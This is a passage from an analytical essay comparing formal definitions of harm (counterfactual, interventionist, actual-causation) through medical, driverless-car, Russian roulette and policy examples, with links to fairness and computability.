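$Y^a$ is the outcome under treatment $a$, and $\mu$ is its utility, which may also depend on the treatment itself. $L$ is the set of known facts about the patient that a doctor can use to tell which option has the better average result, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everyone who shares those facts. Sarvet and Stensrud take no treatment as the standard option. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) applies the idea to several treatments by comparing each with the existing standard of care.

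If doctors know nothing about individual patients in the example, the average utility is 0.8 for either treatment and 0.5 for no treatment. The interventionist definition therefore does not distinguish between the treatments. If treatment 1 is the standard of care, treatment 2 does no harm under this definition, but leaving patients untreated does, because it lowers survival by 30 percentage points.

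| Definition and baseline | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Order, least harmful first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Counterfactual, compared with no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% | No treatment and treatment 1 tie, then treatment 2 |
| Actual-causation, compared with a cure | 46% | 16% | 20% | Treatment 1, treatment 2, no treatment |
| Interventionist, compared with treatment 1 | 30 points | 0 | 0 | Treatments 1 and 2 tie, then no treatment |

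All three definitions rank treatment 1 first or joint first. Their disagreement over whether treatment 2 is more harmful than no treatment is the one that could change a decision. Richens and colleagues would not recommend minimizing harm alone, and their formula also counts the 40 people treatment 2 saves as a benefit. But under their definition, a rule that simply prohibited harm would ban treatment 2 and allow a hospital to treat nobody.

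### The choice of baseline

Beckers and colleagues object to that result. They consider no treatment a highly problematic default, because under it a hospital that turned everyone away would harm nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that using an action as the default does not mean the action is harmless. They hold that the right default depends on the question. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the natural default is no treatment, so leaving a patient untreated is merely a failure to help. The same inaction is harmful when a doctor ignores guidelines that require treatment 1, because the natural default is then treatment 1.

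The choice matters a great deal in the example. The table gives the counterfactual harm of each option under each possible default.

| Default action | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0% |

Any option has zero harm when it is the default, so whoever sets the default keeps one practice from being counted as harmful. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the guidelines are the default, the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants a comparison with not taking it. This is sensible, but it requires the user to have a good idea of what harm is before applying the formula.

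A default utility raises the same problem. Not tipping a waiter harms the waiter if the default is a tip, as in the United States, but not if the default is no tip, as in parts of Europe. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people disagree about.

They also describe a patient who can take medication, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that usually restores full health but sometimes kills. If the risk of death is 10% and the default is full health, their formula gives an expected harm of 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the expected harm of medication falls to zero and that of surgery stays at 0.05, so medication becomes the less harmful option even though the treatments haven't changed.

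The baseline alone can explain the whole difference between the counterfactual and actual-causation figures. Suppose we use the formula of Beckers and colleagues but set each patient's default utility to the outcome that patient would have had without treatment. The default is then 1 for robust patients and 0 for everyone else, so the only deaths that count as harm are those of the ten robust patients who are allergic to treatment 2. The results are 0%, 0% and 10%, the same as those of Richens and colleagues.

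Beckers and colleagues also allow the baseline to be a range, so that an outcome can be neither a harm nor a benefit. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a gift in that range neither harms nor benefits the child, while a cheaper one is a harm and a more expensive one is a benefit. Richens and colleagues treat benefit as the exact opposite of harm.

### What counts as a cause

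With a cure as the default, the notion of cause affects only the four patients who would have died under every option. If a death counted as harm only when the patient would have lived under some other option, the harm would be 46% for no treatment and 16% for each treatment. The broader notion of cause also counts the four patients' deaths under treatment 2, because that treatment killed them before the disease could. These four deaths are the only reason treatment 2 counts as more harmful than treatment 1 under this definition.

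Even that result depends on a medical detail. Suppose treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone and then kills the allergic patients through a separate reaction. The four patients who die after treatment 1 have no such reaction. We could hold that fact fixed, imagine giving them treatment 2 instead, and conclude that they would have lived. Treatment 1 would then also count as a cause of their deaths, and both treatments would have a harm of 20%, even though the survival figures would be the same.

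Richens and colleagues use a similar case to argue that the definition finds harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning in a river, and an officer must decide whether to swim out. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's inaction as a cause of death and as harm. In a longer version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) acknowledge the difficulty but reply that it affects theories of causation in general and that a common remedy is to add norms about how people should behave.

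Their example of a driverless car shows the advantage of the broader notion. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. The system allows drivers ten seconds to take control, so it does not alert Bob, who is in the driving seat. It steers into a safety fence, which injures him, but less severely than hitting the vehicle would have. Swerving left Bob better off than doing nothing would have, so it did no counterfactual harm. Under the broader notion, we hold fixed the fact that the car did not hit the other vehicle. Bob would then have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him, although the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

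Beckers and colleagues add an optional third condition for "strict harm", which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. The swerve does not meet this condition if the only alternative was to do nothing. Bob, however, thinks he could have avoided both the vehicle and the fence if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the swerve was a strict harm when the modeller includes an alert as an alternative, even though the manufacturer left that option out of the software.

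Richens and colleagues can also count the swerve as harmful by using a version of their definition that considers only some of an action's effects. In this case, that version would leave out the worse crash that the swerve prevented. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to obtain a preferred answer. Their own definition allows less freedom, but the treatment example shows that its result still depends on how the modeller describes the causes of death.

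### Individuals and populations

A randomized trial would show survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment, which is enough to apply the interventionist definition. The counterfactual definition also requires knowing which patients would have lived under both options, and this can't be observed because the same patient can't be both treated and left untreated. Based on the survival rates alone, the share of patients who die with treatment 2 but would have lived without it could be anywhere from 0%, if no allergic patients were robust, to 20%, if all of them were. The 10% figure assumes that allergy and robustness are independent.

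Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which chance affects the outcome even after we know everything relevant about a patient. If there are no hidden differences between patients, the approach makes a patient's outcomes with and without treatment independent. Applied to the survival rates alone, it would give a counterfactual harm of $0.5\times0.2=10\%$ for both treatments, so it would not show the contrast that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture. If hidden factors affect both who gets treatment and who recovers, the data generally give only a range, and Watson and Beckers show how further assumptions can narrow it.

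Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medical ethics often works without such figures. Doctors accept a new treatment as a standard of care if patients do as well on average as with the old one, even though some individuals might have done better with the old one. If following the standard of care satisfies "first, do no harm", that principle cannot refer to counterfactual harm. They add that nobody could tell from a policy's results whether it had avoided counterfactual harm, since patients almost never find out what would have happened to them otherwise.

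These are good reasons for a regulator to prefer the interventionist definition, but they don't show that treatment 2 didn't harm the ten robust, allergic patients. A treatment can improve the average outcome while killing people who would otherwise have lived. The interventionist definition detects this only when doctors can tell in advance who those people are.

The interventionist definition becomes more personal as doctors learn more about their patients. If a test could identify the allergic patients, doctors would know that all of them die with treatment 2, while 80% survive with treatment 1. Giving them treatment 2 would then count as interventionist harm. If doctors knew all three features of every patient, each average would cover only patients with identical prospects. The same patients would then count as harmed under the interventionist and counterfactual definitions, provided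 both used the same baseline.

### Adding up harm across people

The designer of a policy that affects many people can combine their harms by counting the people harmed or by measuring how much they lose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the harm rate, the share of people whom an action makes worse off, from the harm value, the average amount lost. A policy that costs 100 people $1 each has a higher harm rate than one that costs a single person $10,000, but a much lower harm value.

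Richens and colleagues simply add up individual harms. Beckers and colleagues think this can work if the defaults are right. In their example, Billy is walking past a hospital where five patients will die without organ transplants. His organs would save all five, but taking them would kill him. Maximizing total utility favours kidnapping him. Beckers and colleagues set each person's default to their current state of health, and conclude that taking the organs harms Billy while leaving him alone harms nobody.

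Their definition does not clearly support this conclusion. The five patients are alive now. If the default is that they stay as they are, their deaths would leave them below it, and a transplant would have prevented those deaths. Both H1 and H2 then hold, so refusing to take Billy's organs harms five people. The refusal is harmless only if each patient's default is death from the illness. But Beckers and colleagues chose a cure as the default for the two treatments, and leaving a dying patient untreated counted as harm. With doing nothing as the default, Richens and colleagues' formula counts Billy's death as a harm and the five rescues as benefits, so it rules out taking his organs only if the harm weight exceeds 4.

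Adding up harms also ignores who bears them. Suppose two policies each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would object more if all the victims belonged to one poor minority than if they were chosen at random. Beckers and colleagues therefore propose adding a penalty $\alpha$ to the total if the average harm in some listed group exceeds the population average by more than $\beta$.

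Somebody has to list the groups beforehand, as with the fairness criteria. The list could include every set of up to five people, which would protect individuals such as Billy from bearing all of a policy's harm. But if every available policy harms some listed group disproportionately, every policy gets the same penalty and the comparison again depends on the totals without the penalty.

### Weighting small probabilities

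Expected harm multiplies each possible harm by its probability, but people often don't judge risks that way. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, or 20% slower, with half that chance. The passenger's utility is 1 for a fast, safe trip, 0.9 for a slow, safe trip and −1,000,000 for death. If the default utility is 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 for the fast car and 0.1 for the slow one. In their example, most people still want the fast car after hearing the accident figures.

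To match such preferences, Beckers and colleagues apply a weighting function $w$ to the probabilities:

$$\text{weighted harm}=\sum_{c}w(\Pr(c))\times\text{harm in }c,$$

where $c$ is a possible set of circumstances, such as one in which the car would crash at full speed but not at the lower speed. If $w$ treats a chance of one in two million as zero, the harm of the fast car falls to zero and that of the slow car stays at 0.1.

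Beckers and colleagues use the same idea to answer a puzzle from Norcross, who argued that people's judgements about harm can run in a circle. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches, the headaches seem worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that risk seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that Norcross described the risk in two different ways. He compared the headaches with the risk of driving out to buy medication, which is familiar and which people ignore, but he compared the one death with the risk from poisonous gas, which is new and frightening and which people exaggerate. Because the two risks have different weights, the judgements don't form a circle.

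This explains the judgements but doesn't justify them. If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, five will die on average, whether the danger is driving or gas. Beckers and colleagues mention that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that deaths rose significantly as a result. They accept that policymakers would have to decide how far to follow people's actual reactions.

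The formula also has a technical weakness. It weights each set of circumstances separately, so the total depends on how finely the modeller divides them. A 1% risk of death would count in full if the model treated it as a single possibility and $w$ left that probability unchanged. If the model split the same risk into 20,000 possibilities, each with a probability of one in two million, the weights that favour the fast car would reduce it to zero.

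## Do the definitions of harm provably conflict?

Two definitions of harm can rank the same treatments differently without contradicting each other. Proving a conflict requires showing that no choice satisfies both. But a doctor can avoid both counterfactual and interventionist harm by taking the default action, as long as both definitions use the same baseline. Provable conflicts do appear once the doctor also has another goal, such as saving as many lives as possible.

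### When harm and benefit count equally

Compare each patient's utility under a treatment with the same patient's utility under the default. If the treatment is better for that patient, the difference is a benefit. If it is worse, the difference is a harm. Each patient's benefit minus harm is therefore just the change in that patient's utility, and averaging over all patients gives Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues:

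$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a],$$

where $a$ is the treatment, $\bar a$ the default, $b$ the benefit and $h$ the harm.

When the default is also the standard option, a treatment does interventionist harm exactly when its expected counterfactual harm exceeds its expected benefit. A doctor who treats whenever expected benefit exceeds expected harm will therefore make the same decisions as one who treats whenever the average outcome improves.

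The two doctors can disagree if one of them gives harm extra weight. Let $g$ be the gain in average utility and $H$ the expected harm, so that the expected benefit is $g+H$. With a harm weight of $\lambda$, the benefit has to exceed $(1+\lambda)H$, which simplifies to

$$g>\lambda H.$$

A treatment with a positive gain smaller than $\lambda H$ improves the average outcome but fails the weighted test. Treatment 2 in the earlier two-treatment example, with a gain of 0.3 and a harm of 0.1, fails at any weight above 3. For any positive weight, the test conflicts in some cases with choosing the best average outcome.

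Beckers and colleagues use this result to clarify a debate about personalized medicine. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive, which sets $\lambda$ to zero. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl think "first, do no harm" requires giving harm more weight than benefit, which makes $\lambda$ positive.

Sometimes every option causes harm under the actual-causation definition. This happens in the same example if the default is a cure. A rule against causing any such harm would then forbid all the doctor's options, but a rule to minimize it would still select treatment 1.

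### Russian roulette

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) gives an example where extra weight on harm leads to a strange recommendation. People forced to play Russian roulette are given a six-chamber gun but may switch to a seven-chamber gun. Each gun holds one bullet. Suppose that 4,200 people face this choice, and that whether a person would die with one gun is independent of whether they would die with the other.

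| | Would survive with seven chambers | Would die with seven chambers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would survive with six chambers | 3,000 | 500 |
| Would die with six chambers | 600 | 100 |

Switching saves 600 people and kills 500 others, so total deaths fall from 700 to 600. But if killing someone counts twice as much as saving someone, the 500 deaths outweigh the 600 rescues, and everyone should keep the deadlier gun. The formula above gives this result for any $\lambda$ greater than 0.2.

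The result depends on which gun people start with. If they started with seven chambers, switching to six would kill 600 and save 500, so under the same rule they should keep the safer gun. The result also assumes that who would die with one gun is independent of who would die with the other. If everyone who would die with seven chambers would also die with six, switching from six to seven would save 100 people and kill nobody, which would satisfy the rule at any weight. The death rates would be the same with or without independence, so no experiment could distinguish the two cases.

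Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating each person's result with each gun as random rather than fixed in advance. Switching guns then lowers every player's risk from 1/6 to 1/7, so the extra weight on harm no longer matters.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reject this solution. They show that it can be carried out in more than one way. Under mild conditions, it also gives the same recommendations as a utility that ignores counterfactuals, and so removes the asymmetry between harm and benefit that it was meant to preserve.

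Koch and colleagues also argue that the original recommendation can be reasonable in other settings. An earlier version of their paper imagined a physician who preferred standard care to a treatment with slightly better average results. In a May 2026 response, *The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil accepted that intuitions about roulette may not apply to medicine but questioned whether medical ethics supports such a utility. The phrase "First, do no harm" does not appear in the Hippocratic Oath. A related Hippocratic text tells doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm", which Mikhaeil interprets as a commitment to each patient rather than a formula for choosing treatments. Mikhaeil adds that patients should weigh the risks and benefits according to their own values. This is a good reason for statisticians not to impose a harm weight on patients, but a patient could still choose to apply one.

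The August 2026 version of Koch and colleagues instead uses a judge who can release a defendant or require cash bail. With the same numbers as in the roulette example, 86% of defendants avoid a new arrest under bail and 83% if released. Bail prevents an arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who worries more about harm done by the state could reasonably prefer release.

That decision does seem reasonable, but perhaps because bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail, including people whose behaviour it doesn't change. A judge could count a fixed burden against every use of bail and reach the same decision without considering counterfactuals. Koch and colleagues themselves point out that a large enough burden would also favour the six-chamber gun.

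Gelman and Mikhaeil had argued that counterfactual utilities are irrational because they violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions under which a person's choices between gambles amount to maximizing expected utility. Koch and colleagues have a stronger answer to this charge. They prove that the axioms hold if an outcome includes what would have happened under the other options. Dying when the other gun would have spared you is then a different outcome from dying when either gun would have killed you. If an outcome includes only what actually happened, the two deaths are the same outcome and the axioms can fail. The proof shows that a person can consistently care about this difference, but not that anyone should.

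People often seem to care about what might have been. In one experiment, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with the probabilities divided by four. A utility that includes regret at missing a better result can explain both.

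### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud describe a case where comparing treatments by counterfactual harm produces a circular ranking. They number six outcomes from worst to best: death within a year (1), tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2), tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3), latent tuberculosis (4), a cure with side effects (5) and a cure without them (6). A patient has three options.

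- Without treatment, one-sixth of patients die and five-sixths still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics and half recover with side effects.
- With weak antibiotics, five-sixths develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics and one-sixth recover without side effects.

If each outcome's number is its utility, all three options average 3.5, so none does interventionist harm compared with another. The table shows how many patients would be better or worse off after each switch. Trials can establish only ranges for these figures.

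| Switch | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---:|---:|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 50–67% | 33–50% |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 50–67% | 33–50% |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 67–83% | 17–33% |

Each switch helps at least as many patients as it hurts. A hospital that always followed the majority could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next, and the last usually beats the first.

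The circle arises because the method counts harms without measuring their size, as Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge. Saving one-sixth of patients from death counts the same as sparing one-sixth of them the side effects of a cure. The formula of Richens and colleagues measures the size of each harm and benefit. Since average utility is always 3.5, their identity implies that total benefit equals total harm for every switch, so the three options tie and the circle disappears.

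But measuring size requires utilities, and the choice of utilities can determine which option ranks first. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, the averages are 4.2 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the averages are 6.7, 5 and 5.8, which reverses the ranking even though both sets of utilities put the six outcomes in the same order. Interventionist harm never produces a circular ranking once the utilities are fixed, but Sawant and Stensrud show that a suitable choice of utilities can produce any ranking of these three options.

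Comparisons can still form a circle even when size counts, if harm has extra weight and the baseline changes between comparisons. Suppose the doctor in the earlier two-treatment example compares two options at a time, using a harm weight of 4.

- With no treatment as the baseline, treatment 2 raises survival by 0.3 but has a harm penalty of 0.4, so the doctor chooses no treatment.
- With treatment 2 as the baseline, treatment 1 does not change overall survival but harms 16% of patients, so the doctor chooses treatment 2.
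- With no treatment as the baseline again, treatment 1 raises survival by 0.3 and harms nobody, so the doctor chooses treatment 1.

The doctor has chosen no treatment over treatment 2, treatment 2 over treatment 1, and treatment 1 over no treatment, so the choices are circular. If the baseline had always been no treatment, the scores would have been 0.8 for treatment 1, 0.5 for no treatment and 0.4 for treatment 2, and the choices would not have been circular. Koch and colleagues prove more generally that preferences can be circular when they depend on which options are on the menu, but not when the whole context is held fixed.

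This circle is also less troubling than it looks, because only one of its three comparisons leads to a switch, from no treatment to treatment 1. In the other two, the doctor keeps the baseline. The weighted rule approves a switch only if $g>\lambda H$, so every switch it approves raises average utility. A hospital that followed the rule could get stuck with a poor treatment, but it could never return to an option it had switched away from.

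### Objectives that ignore what would have happened

Richens and colleagues proved a result against the other side. They define a factual objective as a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, and not on what would otherwise have happened. Survival is one example, and they note that all standard machine learning algorithms use factual objectives. They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected counterfactual harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 saves as many people and harms none.

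Their Theorem 4 states that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes a strictly harmful policy optimal, even if the system is retrained after the change. The theorem requires a default action and at least two others, and assumes that the best result of each action is better than the worst result of any other.

For example, suppose a designer wants a medical AI system to avoid treatment 2, and so subtracts points for deaths that follow it. The system then recommends treatment 1. In a new population, the treatments swap properties, so that treatment 1 cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Survival is still 80% with either treatment, so the system's data look the same as before. Further training changes nothing, and the system keeps recommending treatment 1. Of every 100 patients, that treatment now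 kills ten who would have lived without it.

Richens and colleagues give another example using their model of aripiprazole doses. In the original population, penalizing variation in patients' results favours lower, less harmful doses. In a population where results instead vary most among untreated patients and less at higher doses, the same penalty favours a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than the one with the best average result.

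Subtracting a penalty for counterfactual harm prevents this. If one action has at least as much expected utility as another and causes less harm, it scores higher at any positive harm weight, so the strictly harmful action can never have the highest score. But calculating the penalty requires a correct causal model. In the example where the treatments swap properties, a system with a harm penalty could not detect the change from the same survival data either, and would also need to know how the treatments work.

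The theorem proves that suitable changes exist but does not show that they are common. It also assumes that a system should avoid counterfactual harm. Someone who accepts the interventionist definition would see no reason to prefer either treatment, before or after the swap.

### What a trial can reveal

Although a randomized trial cannot show which patients a treatment harms, it does limit how many there can be. Let $s_0$ be the survival rate without treatment and $s_1$ the rate with it. The people harmed must be among those who would survive untreated and also among those who would die if treated, so there can't be more of them than of either group. If survival is lower with treatment, the share harmed must be at least as large as the drop. The share harmed, $H$, is therefore limited to the range

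$$\max(0,\;s_0-s_1)\le H\le \min(s_0,\;1-s_1).$$

For treatment 2, this gives the range of 0% to 20% mentioned earlier. The upper and lower limits are equal only if everyone or no one dies in one arm of the trial, which Dawid and Senn call "a most unusual state of affairs".

A range is sometimes enough for a decision. Treatment 2 raises survival by 0.3 and harms at most 0.2 of patients, so it passes the weighted test at any weight below 1.5. At higher weights, the answer depends on facts that the trial cannot reveal. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, identified the utilities that avoid this problem, which are sums of terms that each depend on the outcome under just one option. A penalty for harm does not have this form because it depends on both outcomes, applying only to people who would survive without treatment and die with it.

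Calculating the exact share of people harmed requires an extra assumption. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a correlation between each person's outcomes under two actions. Suppose one action is better than another by 1 unit on average, and the outcomes of each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The paper's formula implies that the better action harms 24% of people if the correlation is zero, 1% if it is 0.9 and 30% if it is −0.9. Data cannot show which correlation is right, so the paper recommends trying a range of values.

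### The exchange with Mueller and Pearl

Mueller and Pearl argued that a counterfactual analysis can detect harm that an interventionist one misses. In their hypothetical trial, a drug lowers the death rate among men by 28 percentage points. The trial alone does not show that the drug harms anyone. When Mueller and Pearl add data on men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, they calculate that 21% of all men would die if they took it but live if they did not.

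Sarvet and Stensrud reply in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that this comparison is unfair. The extra data show which treatment each man would have chosen, but Mueller and Pearl used that information only in the counterfactual analysis. The figures in the rejoinder imply the following numbers for 1,000 men.

| Men | Number | Deaths if all take the drug | Deaths if none take it |
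|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Would choose the drug | 700 | 210 | 700 |
| Would decline the drug | 300 | 300 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 510 | 790 |

The drug lowers the death rate by 70 percentage points among men who would choose it and raises it by 70 percentage points among men who would decline it. An interventionist analysis of the two groups therefore also detects harm and shows who is at risk. If each man received the treatment he would have chosen, only 300 would die.

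Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree in this sense. To prove from a trial alone that some counterfactual harm occurs, researchers must find that the treatment is worse on average. If they also have data on people's own choices, they must find that it is worse on average for those who would choose it or for those who would decline it. The 21% figure could be exact only because, in this extreme example, every man who would choose the drug dies without it and every man who would decline it dies with it.

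This answers the claim that detecting harm requires counterfactual analysis, at least when there are two options and two outcomes. It doesn't resolve the disagreement over roulette, because a weighted rule depends on how much harm occurs, not just whether any does. Although the two approaches agree about what the data prove, both can still miss harm. From the survival rates alone, neither would detect that treatment 2 kills ten in every 100 patients.

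### Norcross's circle

The circle of judgements that Norcross described also conflicts with adding up harms. Norcross thinks most people would consider one premature death worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if a headache does any harm and total harm is a sum, enough headaches must outweigh a death. For example, if a death were ten million times as bad as a headache, eleven million headaches would be worse than the death.

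Even harms of such different kinds seem to add up. If people think headache medicine is worth the small risk of driving to buy it, then as a group they accept some deaths in exchange for curing headaches.

The probability weights that Beckers and colleagues proposed make each person's judgements consistent. But a policymaker who used the actual probabilities for both driving and poisonous gas would still have to reject one of Norcross's three judgements. Together the three judgements rank events in a circle, which no rule that gives each event a single total can do.

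### Non-interference and unanimity

*On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2013) proves a different kind of conflict. It concerns a formal principle of non-interference, inspired by John Stuart Mill's view that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Suppose society ranks policy A above policy B, and one person's welfare then changes in a way that affects nobody else. If that person still prefers A, then under the principle, society should not respond by switching to B.

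Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani's *The contradiction of classical liberalism and libertarianism* (LSE Business Review, 2017) gives the example of a society that has chosen a flat tax over a progressive one. You then break your leg. If you still prefer the flat tax, switching to the progressive tax would penalize you for an accident that hurt nobody else.

Choosing the policy with the highest total welfare can violate this principle. Suppose the flat tax gives you 10 units of welfare and your neighbour 4, while the progressive tax gives you 5 and your neighbour 8. The flat tax has the higher total, 14 against 13. After your accident, you would have 4 units under the flat tax and 3 under the progressive one. You still prefer the flat tax, but the progressive tax now has the higher total, 11 against 8, so society switches to it.

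Choosing the policy that is best for the worst-off person avoids this problem when people suffer losses, but not when they make gains. Suppose policy A gives you 3 units and your neighbour 4, while policy B gives you 2 and your neighbour 9. Society chooses A because the worst-off person gets 3 units instead of 2. If you then gain 5 units under both policies, you still prefer A, but society switches to B because the worst-off person now has 4 units under A and 7 under B.

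Mariotti and Veneziani prove more generally that a complete ranking of social outcomes must be dictatorial if it satisfies unrestricted non-interference and ranks one outcome above another whenever everyone is better off in it. In a dictatorial ranking, the outcome that is better for one particular person always ranks higher, whatever happens to everyone else. They discuss the implications for liberal political philosophy in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2017).

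Restricting the principle to losses removes the contradiction. Lombardi and his co-authors call this version the harm principle and show that it is compatible with unanimity. If policies must also treat people the same regardless of who they are, the harm principle leads to strongly egalitarian policies, which many supporters of non-interference would not expect or want. These results show that a rule against penalizing people can have unacceptable consequences when it applies to every change in welfare, and that limiting it to losses is enough to avoid dictatorship. They do not show that the definitions of harm conflict, because none of the results depends on a definition of harm.

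## Is fairness a good guide to what will happen with harm?

Fairness is only one of the concepts people have tried to define mathematically. Its definitions provably conflict, but rival definitions of some other concepts have turned out to be equivalent. Harm resembles fairness in several ways, but a rule against harm is often easier to satisfy than a fairness criterion.

### What fairness and harm have in common

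"Fairness" and "harm" each cover several concerns. The instructions for Anthropic's model Claude in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) list many things to weigh, including how likely an action is to cause harm, how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether Claude would cause it directly. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, complain that no agreed list of harms exists and propose their own.

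Like the fairness criteria, each formal definition of harm matches a reasonable complaint. Counterfactual harm matches a family's complaint that a drug killed someone who would have lived without it. Interventionist harm matches a regulator's objection that a new treatment has worse average results, and actual-causation harm matches Bob's complaint about the driverless car that injured him.

The definitions of fairness agree with one another in special cases, and so do the definitions of harm. The fairness criteria can all hold at once when base rates are equal. Sawant and Stensrud point out that counterfactual and interventionist rules recommend the same treatments when there are only two outcomes and harm counts the same as benefit. Richens and colleagues show how to recover the actual-causation definition from their own when there is a single action and a single outcome.

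The two rules about harm always agree when there are two outcomes and equal weights. This agreement is stronger in one respect than the agreement about fairness, because a tool can violate most fairness criteria even when base rates are equal, as Hedden's coin case showed.

Fairness and harm are also connected, because choosing a fairness criterion partly means deciding which harms matter most. Friedler and colleagues concluded from their work on incompatible notions of fairness that progress requires people to state which harms they want to prevent. People who disagree about whether needless detention is worse than a missed crime can therefore end up disagreeing about which error rates to equalize.

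### Can an option be harmless on every definition?

The fairness theorems show that, with a few exceptions, no predictor can meet all the conditions. Most results about harm show only that two definitions rank the same options differently. That matters to a doctor who wants the least harmful treatment, but a doctor who only wants to avoid harm may still find an option that is harmless under every definition.

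Fairness criteria require equality between groups, while a rule against harm usually requires only that nobody falls below a baseline. Making everyone better off can satisfy several rules against harm at once. For example, a treatment that immediately cured every patient, with no side effects, would be harmless on all the main definitions. By contrast, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ between groups.

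Perfect cures are rare, but taking a shared baseline action avoids both counterfactual and interventionist harm. It also avoids actual-causation harm if each person's default utility is their utility under that action, because nobody then falls below the default. In the earlier two-treatment example, treatment 1 is also harmless on all three definitions when the baseline is no treatment.

Doing nothing counts as harmless when harm is measured against doing nothing, but it may count as harmful against another baseline. Some AI safety proposals use doing nothing as the baseline. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), designers specify a harmful event, and a guardrail withholds any prediction that would raise the odds of that event too much compared with giving no prediction. Withholding a prediction always passes this test, even if a patient will probably die without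 the information.

If two definitions use different baselines, satisfying both may be impossible. Suppose a river is shifting away from Ben's farm and towards Alice's. A water authority can build a bank to keep the river where it is.

| | Alice's income | Ben's income |
|---|---:|---:|
| Now | 5 | 5 |
| If the authority does nothing | 8 | 2 |
| If the authority builds the bank | 5 | 5 |

Building the bank leaves Alice worse off than she would be if the authority did nothing. Doing nothing leaves Ben worse off than he is now. The authority can satisfy a rule based on either comparison, but it can't satisfy both rules.

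The same conflict arises whenever doing nothing would leave someone worse off than before and every alternative would leave someone worse off than if nothing were done. Many public policies fit that description because people gain and lose from unplanned changes. The argument resembles the fairness theorems and, like them, has exceptions, but it matters only to someone who thinks both rules are necessary. A defender of Zhou's causal version of the temporal account could reply that the river causes Ben's loss, so the authority does not harm him by doing nothing.

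### Computability, privacy and voting

Computability is the best-known case of different formal definitions agreeing. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to define which functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church proposed a system for manipulating symbols, Kurt Gödel proposed a class of equations, and Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes on a tape. The three definitions look different, but Church, Turing and Stephen Kleene proved that they cover the same functions of whole numbers.

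These proofs do not establish that the definitions match the informal idea, because nobody can prove a theorem about an informal idea, but people agreed about the test cases. In 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann showed that an earlier class of functions, called primitive recursive, was too small by describing a function outside it. Anyone could follow the rules for calculating Ackermann's function, so nobody defended the smaller class by denying that the function was computable. Philosophers who study harm, however, often defend their definitions by rejecting the intuition behind a counterexample.

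Even computability has competing definitions when the inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. In one approach, a machine reads the digits one by one, so it can never confirm that a number is exactly zero. In another, introduced by Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale, a machine handles each real number as a single object and can test for zero in one step. However, that machine cannot calculate the exponential function exactly, while the first can calculate it to any desired accuracy, so neither definition includes everything the other does.

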